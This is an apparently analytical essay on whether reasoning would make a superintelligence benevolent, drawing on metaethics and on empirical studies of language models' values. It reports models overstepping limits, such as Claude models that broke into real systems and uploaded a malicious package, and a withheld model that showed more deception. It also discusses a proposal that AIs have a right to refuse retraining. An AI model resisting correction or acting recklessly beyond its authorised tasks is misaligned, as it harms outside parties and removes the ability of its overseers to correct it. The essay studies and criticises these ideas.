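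Dale and Saad conclude that an AI should err toward changing its values too little. Responding wrongly to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, and responding correctly wouldn't fix one that was already dangerous. Overseers should also be able to correct its mistakes later. This caution seems sensible, but it means giving up some of the hope that a superintelligence would reason its way to better values than ours, because it would also slow the AI's response to good arguments.

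### A parliament of AIs

Dale and Saad propose giving power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, but not to any individual member. The parliament could act only if all its members, or a large majority, agreed. An argument that corrupted one member would then probably fail to persuade the others, and the parliament would do nothing until people had investigated.

In their illustration, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers show them invented evidence that evolution gave people the belief that premature death is bad, for reasons unconnected with any moral truth. The copies then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget. The person is imaginary, but the copies aren't told this. If the rules require unanimity, one vote against is enough to prevent the killing.

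Dale and Saad acknowledge that doing nothing isn't always safe, for example when the AI is driving on a motorway. Members might collude or talk each other into a mistake, so it may be better for them to reason and vote separately. Dale and Saad also suggest that humans could have a veto.

The protection depends heavily on how different the members are. If they all fall for the same bad arguments, three members are no safer than one, and three copies of one model playing different philosophers may fall for mostly the same ones. Models from different companies would help only if their values differed enough.

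### Are models' preferences becoming more impartial?

Mazeika and colleagues investigated how alike models' values are. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property, and made them choose one from each pair. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, the researchers gave each outcome a range of scores, in the form of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance that a model prefers x to y is then

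P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time. When one set of scores predicts nearly all of a model's choices, its preferences are coherent.

More capable models had more coherent preferences. The largest models had circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples. More capable models from different companies also had more similar preferences. Larger models were less willing to accept a future in which their preferences had changed, as we would expect from the argument for goal preservation.

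But the models were not converging on universal benevolence. OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. It might deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

The way models counted lives also fits badly with benevolence. Mazeika and colleagues found that the value models placed on saving lives often followed a logarithmic curve very closely, so going from 10 lives saved to 20 was worth as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. If everyone's good counts equally, the second step is worth a hundred times as much. The curve may partly reflect difficulty telling large numbers apart, which is common in humans too.

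### How much do forced choices reveal?

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that the preferences are as coherent as they look. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. To test this, they took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. For example, a set might range from a drug that slightly relieves a disease to one that cures it. They compared 100 such sets with 30 fixed alternatives, asking each question 20 times. A model passed a comparison only if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. The table shows how often three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed, with and without time to reason before answering.

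| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Coherence did not rise steadily with model size, but reasoning improved it in every case. The test is strict, since a model fails if it chooses a better version 48 percent of the time and a worse one 50 percent. Even so, the effect of reasoning is large, which gives some support to the idea that thinking makes a mind's values more consistent. This doesn't support the idea that thinking makes those values kinder, because values can be perfectly coherent and still cruel, as Street's Caligula example shows.

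A model's preferences also depend on what it is doing when asked. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices with no context and in four writing tasks (a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post and a video script). The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between settings, but the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another typically varied by a factor of about 2.5. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It never did this with no context or when writing a news article or Reddit post. A figure like ten American lives for one Japanese life may therefore describe a model's preferences in one setting rather than its settled values.

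Stated preferences may not motivate models either. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured which outcomes seven models preferred, then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either highly or near the bottom. Blinded judges preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging a model to do well produced the better piece 76.8 percent of the time, so the models were able to improve their work.

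This resembles the gap between moral judgment and motivation in people, but it might be a virtue, since a good translator doesn't do worse work for clients whose causes she likes less. The models did write worse when success would fund something plainly harmful, winning 40.5 percent of comparisons with work that had no cause attached. But Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, so the result is better evidence that training affects conduct than that moral insight does.

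### Does longer reasoning change moral judgments?

Many recent models can reason at length before answering, and users can switch this on or off. Researchers can therefore compare a model with itself, a cleaner test than comparing ethicists with other professors. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five models from different American and Chinese developers, with reasoning off and on. Overall agreement between the models was 0.78 with reasoning off and 0.79 with it on, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

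Without reasoning, the five models disagreed on 21 scenarios. On these, an average of 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed without reasoning and 6.7 with reasoning. Madur treats this increase as only suggestive, since it would not survive a correction for the number of comparisons in the study. The scenarios were also grouped because the models had disagreed on them, and models' answers vary a little from one run to the next, so some of the disagreements would probably have disappeared on a second run even without reasoning. Similarly, when the models reasoned, they no longer all agreed on four of the 79 scenarios that had been unanimous.

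Madur also tested a simple kind of impartiality, using ten cases, each in three versions that differed only in details such as a person's race, nationality or age. DeepSeek's model gave inconsistent verdicts in three of the ten cases without reasoning and in one with it. Two other models improved from two inconsistent cases to one, and the remaining two stayed at one. The numbers are tiny, but the direction is encouraging. The results show something like obedience to Sidgwick's axiom of justice, that similar cases deserve the same verdict, though a consistent rational egoist could also pass this test.

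Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found a clearer difference between models and people. They asked both to choose between two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had a history of heavy drinking, smoking or drug use. Models and people agreed almost exactly about how responsible patients are for such behaviour. But 67.6 percent of people gave the kidney to the patient with the healthier history, whereas most models chose at random. Reasoning models favoured that patient only 9.4 percent of the time. Models also rated deciding on the basis of past behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale).

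Here the models look more impartial than we do, since they didn't give the drinker's life less weight. Reasoning didn't bring them closer to the human choice. In most model families, it made them hold the patient *more* responsible, yet they still preferred to choose at random. Hosseini and colleagues see this as a stable commitment to fairness rather than a habit of avoiding controversy, because the models gave fairness as their reason. That is plausible, but training can teach a model a principle as well as an answer. Developers have strong reasons to reward models for treating people equally, so we can explain the commitment without supposing that the models discovered anything about morality.

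Discussion itself may move models towards impartial concern. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) used the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale and found that models scored higher on impartial beneficence when they deliberated in groups than when they answered alone. In human experiments, a few minutes of careful thought made no such difference. The result favours the optimist, but the scale measures only agreement with statements. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), which adapts the scale for models, quotes the statement that it is wrong to keep money you don't need if you could give it to effective causes. A model has no money, so it can agree without giving anything up.

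Reasoning can also make a model easier to lead astray. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) studied how models respond when someone invokes a moral authority to push them towards a worse answer. GPT-4o gave way about 10 percent of the time at baseline, 32 percent when it first wrote a sentence or two of reasoning, and 56 percent when it could reason at any length. On factual questions, the nine models in the study distinguished fairly well between pushes towards better answers and pushes towards worse ones, but on moral questions they hardly did. A model that moves as readily towards the worse answer as towards the better one is suggestible, so we learn little from its agreement with a good moral argument. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones trained specifically to reason may do better.

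### Why might models agree?

Models from rival companies could agree about ethics because they were trained on the same texts, rather than because they each discovered the same truths. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data made their models' preferences converge. Madur makes a similar point about trolley problems, which philosophers have discussed so often that a model may reproduce the usual answer from its training data. The models disagreed most about cases on which philosophers also disagree, which is what we would expect if they were repeating the literature.

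Similar training could have the same effect. *CORDA* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested avoided causing direct harm even when another choice would have led to less harm overall. They switched to minimising total harm only when explicitly instructed to, and some did so unreliably. *CORDA* notes that ordinary safety training already teaches models to follow rules such as "avoid direct personal harm". The models' agreement is therefore weak evidence that the rule is correct, and it counts against the expectation that models will converge on maximising everyone's good.

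Models also shift in the same direction on questions where there is no truth to discover, so discovering a truth can't explain the shift. Trhlik and colleagues asked their five models which of two countries has better "vibes", cooler people or a more interesting culture. The models came from American, French and Chinese developers, but when writing a video script, all five shifted towards countries of the Global South.

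People can agree on a verdict for different reasons, as Ben and Carla did in opposing the death penalty. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) therefore compares both the judgments that people and models make and the grounds they give, such as harm, fairness or a broken promise. This is an improvement, but models trained on the same texts could also give the same reasons. To test whether reasoning produces agreement, researchers would need models trained on different texts and different ratings. If such models disagreed widely at first and agreed more as they reasoned, shared data would be a much less plausible explanation for their agreement.

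### Great theorems and reckless conduct

In mathematics, models now go beyond what they have read. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof the next month, as Dan Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026). The committee's members, Douglas, Gross and colleagues, added in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it. In November, the Riemann hypothesis was also proved with the help of AI. Mathematicians had been trying to settle the first question for decades and the second for more than 150 years.

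Models' conduct did not improve to match. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. OpenAI's safety chief said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed increased deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

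The same month, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but the tests were misconfigured and connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the conduct misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had tried to hide their actions.

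These cases count against the idea that theoretical ability automatically brings good conduct. They don't refute the claim that a superintelligence would be benevolent, since none of these models exceeds people in virtually every domain. A realist can also say that proving theorems isn't the kind of rationality that reveals moral reasons. An optimist can add that the Claude models were partly wrong about the facts, and that a better reasoner might have realised the systems were real.

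But the models did have evidence that they might be harming someone. A person who cared about strangers and had the same evidence would have stopped to check, even if she thought the system was probably a simulation. Even if she saw only a 10 percent chance that it was real, breaking in would have risked intruding on real people, and she could have checked with little effort. The models were clever enough to work that out, so they seem to have lacked the concern that would have made them stop.

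## What does each position predict about the values of advanced AI?

Almost every position can explain why Claude models broke into other people's systems, since none of those models was a superintelligence. The positions differ much more in their predictions about minds that reason far better than we do.

Suppose three companies each build a superintelligence. The first is a chatbot trained on human writing and ratings. The second is the paperclip maker, trained only on mathematics, science and engineering. The third is a trader, trained in a simulated economy where any machine that cheated soon lost all its trading partners. Each company then has its system think about ethics for as long as it takes, with no contact with the other two.

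The final column of the table names authors who have published the prediction, or something close to it, and marks the rest as inferred.

| Position | Would the three agree? | Would they act on it? | What would count against the position? | Who predicts this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitionist realism with internalism | Yes, on self-evident principles, perhaps including benevolence | They would have some motive to, perhaps a weak one | Excellent reasoners understand the principles but don't find them evident | *Against Coercion* on agreement; Forethought on motivation |
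| Intuitionist realism without internalism | Yes, on the same principles | Only if they also want to do what is right | The same observation | Forethought, about people |
| Realism defended only by third factors | Only where training favoured things that really are good | Probably, if training rewarded acting on those beliefs | The paperclip maker comes to share our moral beliefs | Inferred |
| Naturalist realism | Yes, on which rules help a society to cooperate or flourish | Only if that serves their goals | They agree on every ordinary fact and still disagree about what is right | *Against Coercion* on cooperation; the rest inferred |
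| Kantian constructivism | Yes, on respecting every agent | Yes, as far as they are rational | The paperclip maker refuses, and nobody can find a contradiction in its reasoning | Kornai and colleagues |
| Street's constructivism | No, unless they began with similar values | Yes, because the values are their own | Very different values lead to the same conclusion | Inferred; Forethought predicts much the same from subjectivism |
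| Global debunking, with no moral knowledge | Only on suspending judgment | They would pursue whatever other goals they had | They agree on a moral principle that neither training nor usefulness explains | Partly Dale and Saad |

### Truths that any good reasoner can see

If intuitionist realism is correct, the three machines should agree about basic moral principles for the same reason they would agree about prime numbers. Agreement from the paperclip maker would be the best evidence for this view, because that machine couldn't have copied the principles from Sidgwick.

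To make this prediction testable, a realist would have to define good thinking beforehand, without including the right moral answers in the definition. She might require a machine to outdo every human at mathematics, make no errors of fact or logic, and state the case for benevolence as well as Sidgwick could. If many machines met that standard and still didn't find the axiom evident, that would be strong evidence against intuitionism.

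In their Forethought essay on convergence, Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill think that realism makes agreement more likely but widens the gap between what morality requires and what people want to do anyway. If internalism is true, people may avoid learning moral truths that would require sacrifices, as someone might avoid a lecture about how much to give to charity. If externalism is true, they can agree with everything in the lecture and still give nothing.

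Moorhouse and MacAskill are describing people, but their point suggests looking at whether machines with bad goals avoid ethics. Such a machine has a reason to avoid it if internalism is true, because forming moral beliefs could motivate it to act against its goals. Externalism removes that reason, since the machine could learn about ethics, as it could about geology, without being motivated to change what it does.

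### Knowledge that depends on a mind's history

Realists who rely only on third factors should expect much less agreement. The chatbot would pick up our belief that survival is good. The trader might come to believe that keeping bargains is good, and it would be right if cooperation really is good. The paperclip maker would have no similar route to true moral beliefs. If it did arrive at our moral beliefs, realism could still be true, but something other than a third factor would have to explain how it reached them.

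A naturalist expects all three to work out which rules help societies cooperate. *Against Coercion* adds that machines might come to *follow* such rules, through something like convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies because both had to swim fast. In the same way, any social species probably needs a rule against killing members of its own group, so a society of machines might adopt one too.

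This is plausible for the trader, but the rule protects only members of the group, and humans might not belong to it. *Against Coercion* makes the prediction conditional on cooperation continuing to benefit both sides, and cooperation might stop benefiting machines once they no longer needed us.

*Against Coercion* therefore asks why a machine that cares about people wouldn't delete that concern when it became inconvenient. It imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop us caring about babies. Most of us would refuse the pill, even for a reward, because we care about babies now. A machine that cared about people might refuse to edit itself for the same reason. This is a good answer, but like the argument for goal preservation, it applies equally well to the paperclip maker. It gives us a reason to expect a machine to keep good values, but no reason to expect it to acquire them.

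### Agency, personal values and suspended judgment

Kornai and colleagues expect any sufficiently rational machine to accept Gewirth's principle. *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations* (Kornai, 2025) suggests that it wouldn't be hard to turn a language model into an agent that sets its own goals, and that we could detect such agents because they have to declare themselves. On this view, a machine that declares itself an agent submits to the principle. But the declaration is much easier to observe than the submission. The paperclip maker could announce that it is an agent and still deny that its needs give anybody a duty.

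Street's constructivism predicts that the three AIs would arrive at different moralities. The chatbot would end up with a more consistent version of human values, the trader with a sophisticated ethics of bargaining, and the paperclip maker with a clearly worked-out set of values centered on paperclips. Each would act on its conclusions because they would follow from what it already cared about.

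Even the values of several chatbots might diverge. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. People who start at the same spot and walk 10 metres in any direction are still close together, but after 100 miles they may be far apart. If there are no moral truths to guide reflection, each thinker also has to choose how to reflect, including how much weight to give simplicity and how far to stray from their original views.

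For this reason, Forethought doubts the popular view that humans would converge with each other but not with AIs. It considers two other outcomes more likely: hardly any minds converge, or a fair share of humans, aliens and AIs do. That seems right about the details of an ideal future, which shared human preferences are too vague to settle. But people who never agree on those details could still agree that nobody should kill everyone, and that agreement matters more for safety.

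*Meta-ethics and AI* objects that relativism can describe a moral clash between humans and a superintelligence but can't settle it. Relativists usually ask us to be tolerant because we would have shared other people's views if we had grown up in their culture, but nobody can imagine growing up as a superintelligence. The first objection also applies to Street's view, but it isn't evidence against that view. If humans and the machine have no common standard, a theory that supplied one would be mistaken.

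If global debunkers are right, all three machines should eventually suspend judgment about morality, which would probably affect the chatbot most. *Meta-ethics and AI* discusses a related case, a superintelligence convinced that all human moral claims are false. Such a superintelligence would probably ignore our moral objections and might advise us to stop using moral language, but it could still treat us well if it happened to like us.

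### Multiplying the five claims

The argument that reasoning alone would make a superintelligence benevolent needs five claims. Each probability below assumes that the claims above it are true, so we can multiply the probabilities. We invented the numbers to show how the arithmetic works. Bold type marks the claim that changes.

| Claim | Starting point | Moral truths become certain | Moral beliefs prove powerful | Moral beliefs prove feeble |
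|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral truths or requirements bind every rational agent | 60% | **100%** | 60% | 60% |
| They require impartial concern | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reasoning can find them | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| They move an agent strongly enough | 40% | 40% | **80%** | **10%** |
| The AIs that people build are agents of this kind | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All five | 3% | 5% | 6% | 0.75% |

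On these numbers, proving that binding moral truths exist would raise the result only from 3 to 5 percent. Even certainty that moral truths move agents strongly enough, the least likely claim in the table, would raise it only to 7.5 percent.

An argument can also change the probabilities of several claims at once. Someone convinced by Gewirth might raise the claims about binding requirements, finding them and being moved by them to 90 percent each. But she might lower the claim about impartial concern to 10 percent, because Gewirth's principle requires less than universal benevolence. Her combined estimate would be about 3.6 percent, hardly different from before, although she would now think a superintelligence much more likely to respect people's freedom.

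These figures leave out the chance that designers make a superintelligence benevolent. Suppose that chance is 40 percent, another invented number, if reasoning alone doesn't make it benevolent. The overall probability of benevolence is then 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.4, or about 42 percent. Doubling the chance that reasoning alone is enough, from 3 to 6 percent, would raise this to about 44 percent. Improving the designers' chance from 40 to 50 percent would raise it to about 52 percent. For someone already confident in the five claims, better design would raise the probability much less.

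### Would a benevolent superintelligence keep us?

Universal benevolence doesn't guarantee that people alive today will survive. Suppose the Earth's resources could support any one of three populations, again with invented amounts of well-being.

| Population | Well-being of each | Total | Average | Well-being of people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion humans | 50 | 500 billion | 50 | 500 billion |
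| 1 trillion digital minds | 100 | 100 trillion | 100 | 0 |
| 1 million digital minds | 1,000 | 1 billion | 1,000 | 0 |

An AI that maximised total well-being would replace us with the trillion digital minds, and one that maximised average well-being would replace us with the million. Only an AI that gave priority to people who already exist would keep us. All three could claim to count everyone's good equally, because they differ over who "everyone" includes and how to combine their well-being.

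Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Which consequentialism?*, call such open questions the "free variables" of consequentialism. According to the summary in LessWrong's *Moral divergence*, utilitarians who care about pleasure disagree about how much each experience is worth, and those who care about preferences disagree about whether a preference has to come true or the person only has to feel satisfied. If a mother wants her children to be safe, the first view requires the AI to protect them, while the second would let it just convince her that they are fine.

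Human utilitarians usually give similar advice despite these differences, but Shulman and colleagues don't think this shows that utilitarian machines would behave alike. Like Haidt, they think people's intuitions usually come before their theories. Two human utilitarians may therefore agree because they share intuitions, whereas a machine that had only the theory would lack anything its designers forgot to include.

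People with different values may also agree on what to do only because their power is limited. Forethought points out that someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfied preferences can both support curing a disease. With far more power, the first might turn people into minds in constant bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy. Even two utilitarians who agreed that only pleasure matters could disagree about which experiences are best or which physical structures produce them most efficiently, and a small difference could make each one's ideal future nearly worthless to the other.

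An AI that cared about preferences would not necessarily protect us either. *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* begins with a question from an online forum in 2007 about whether it would be easier to change people's preferences than to change the universe. An AI that maximised the satisfaction of whoever existed might kill everyone and create people who were easier to please, or persuade us to like the world as it is.

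Pearce is an optimist, but he accepts that a superintelligence's benevolence might not favour humans. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, he argues that a mind that fully understood other minds would feel their pain as its own. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia have a mild form of this ability, and feel a touch on their own skin when they see someone else touched. A superintelligence with a perfect version, he argues, couldn't wantonly hurt anyone. But he doubts that it would want "omnivorous killer apes" like us around in our current form, and suggests that it might turn our matter into "a blissful smart angel".

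A reader, G Gordon Worley III, objects that people empathise because they use the same mental machinery to model themselves and others, and that a superintelligence might work differently. Pearce grants that a machine with no feelings could fill the universe with bliss or misery without understanding what it was doing. So his argument covers only superintelligences with rich feelings, and a company could build a very powerful machine that lacks them. Even for machines with rich feelings, the argument offers humans little security.

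It may be consistent to reply that we ought to welcome the angels if they really would have better lives, but most people who hope for a benevolent superintelligence hope it will be good to *them*.

*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) proposes eight principles that a sentient superintelligence might apply to us, with subjective levels of confidence and no supporting data. Van Belle is highly confident that it might treat us as it hopes a more advanced successor will treat it. It might also protect beings whose sentience is uncertain, but put its own needs above ours. Van Belle has little confidence that it would favour us because we made it.

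The hope about successors seems weaker than Van Belle suggests. A superintelligence's kindness to us would help it later only if its successor copied or rewarded that kindness. If it could design the successor, it could instead make the successor care about its predecessor and not about us.

MacAskill has been developing a theory that might give a maximiser some reason to keep humans. On his "saturation view", which he described to Rob Wiblin in a February 2026 interview, variety is valuable in itself, and each extra copy of the same kind of life adds less value. A superintelligence that accepted this wouldn't fill the universe with copies of the single best life, and might keep human lives as one kind among many, though perhaps only a few of them. MacAskill recognises a drawback, which is that the view also limits how much additional suffering of a familiar kind can matter, however many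 beings endure it.

We might instead bargain with a benevolent superintelligence. Forethought suggests that groups with different moral views could reach something like Bostrom's compromise over the Milky Way through trade. A maximiser would lose something by agreeing, though very little, so it would need a reason to trade. If it could take the Milky Way anyway, we would have nothing to offer. Trade also makes threats possible, since one side might threaten to create whatever the other considers terrible.

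Humans would be safest with an AI that was somewhat partial to us, or that refused to kill people even for a greater good. Benevolence requires neither, but designers could aim for both.

### What should developers do?

All seven positions give developers a reason to start a machine off with decent values. Even an intuitionist who accepts internalism must allow that a strong drive to make paperclips could outweigh a machine's moral motives. The positions differ on how freely the machine should revise its values later.

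Intuitionists have the best reason to let a superintelligence revise its values. If it could see moral truths that we have missed, fixing today's values would stop it from correcting our mistakes. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) also opposes fixed values, but on the grounds that humans don't agree on what morality is, so any fixed choice would treat the morality of one time and place as universal. An AI with values fixed in 1800, for example, might have permanently endorsed slavery.

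*Bounded Morality* (2026) recommends building systems whose moral reasoning expands with their computing power, instead of systems that only learn human morality. A machine with more capacity could consider more of the beings affected by an action and reason further about the effects on them. But the paper doesn't argue for any particular values, and the paperclip maker could use the added capacity to reason about making paperclips instead.

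*Against Coercion* would give machines the most freedom. It argues that threatening to retrain an AI gives it a reason to fake good values, so AIs that qualify as agents should have a legal right to modify themselves and to refuse changes by others. The worry about faking is reasonable, but this remedy would be very dangerous if training had gone wrong because, if Street is right, a machine with bad values could refuse correction and keep those values forever.

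An externalist would advise developers to give the machine a wish to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who wants to help the poor because she thinks it best might carry on even if she learned that something else was better, whereas someone who wants to do what is best would change her plans. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this second motive wanting the good *de dicto*. A machine with this motive could correct its morality, but it would also follow the moral truth if that truth was alien and bad for us.

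If Street's constructivism or third-factor realism is right, the choice of an AI's starting values matters much more, because reflection can't be relied on to repair them. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton reached a similar conclusion for a different reason in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (2009). They argue that people can give a machine incentives to cooperate while they are more powerful than it is, but once it can force its preferences on everyone, it must want the same outcomes as humanity for their own sake. They add that a motivational system that produces good behaviour in a weak machine might lead to catastrophe as the machine's knowledge and abilities grow.

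We can give an AI good starting values without making them permanent. Most people want to be able to learn from their moral mistakes, so even on Street's view, an AI that stopped us from changing our minds would be acting against our values.

A naturalist would want the machine to learn what helps people and to care about it. *Meta-ethics and AI* suggests that such a machine could measure things like health and happiness, which would make its moral decisions easier to check. But these measures might leave out part of what is good, and a machine that cared only about happiness scores could pressure people into reporting higher ones. A Kantian would want the machine to see itself as one agent among others. A global debunker would warn developers not to make safety depend on the machine's moral beliefs, since a good argument might lead it to give them up.

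Nobody knows which position is right, and building any one of them into an AI carries risks. *Meta-ethics and AI* gives these examples:

- A realist AI might rigidly impose a harmful policy because it mistook a bias for a moral fact.
- An AI that treated morality as an expression of attitudes might learn to maximise approval and repeat society's prejudices.
- An AI that considered morality a useful fiction might pursue a substitute, such as a harm index, and have no way to notice when the index was wrong.
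- An AI that accepted several irreducible values might be unable to decide in an emergency.

MacAskill told Wiblin that AIs should have broad prosocial drives, such as prompting users to consider other people, but should not promote one particular moral view. He also thinks no one should try to build a utopia now, because we don't know what the best future is. He would aim instead for *viatopia*, his term for a state from which society can steer itself towards something good, and would keep power widely distributed along the way. This is a hedge, because it would leave room for moral discovery if realists are right and would keep any one set of values from taking over if they are wrong.

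MacAskill also suggests training AIs to be averse to risk and then making deals with them, which doesn't depend on the AIs having good values. Suppose an AI has a 50 percent chance of taking over a world economy worth $1 quadrillion. If it values each dollar equally, it won't cooperate for less than $500 trillion. An AI that strongly preferred a safe reward to a gamble might settle for far less. Such a deal could work even with the paperclip maker, as long as it wasn't sure of winning and trusted us to pay.

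Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that people should act mainly on the assumption that many minds *would* converge. In their illustration, you have a billionth of all power. If nobody's values converge, the future will be good by your standards only to the extent that you control it, so even a hundredfold increase in your power would improve the future by only about a millionth of what you could achieve with all of it. If many minds converge, suppose that civilisation has an 80 percent chance of surviving and would then achieve 10 percent of its potential. Raising its chance of survival by one in 100,000 would do as much good as that hundredfold increase in power, and they think a person who devoted their life to this could raise it by more.

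This is a good reason for most people not to seek power, but it applies less well to AI developers. Forethought makes an exception for anyone who could enormously multiply their own power, and a company that built the first superintelligence might do that. If minds don't converge, the values the company chose could decide most of what happened, so it would have much more reason than the rest of us to prepare for that possibility.
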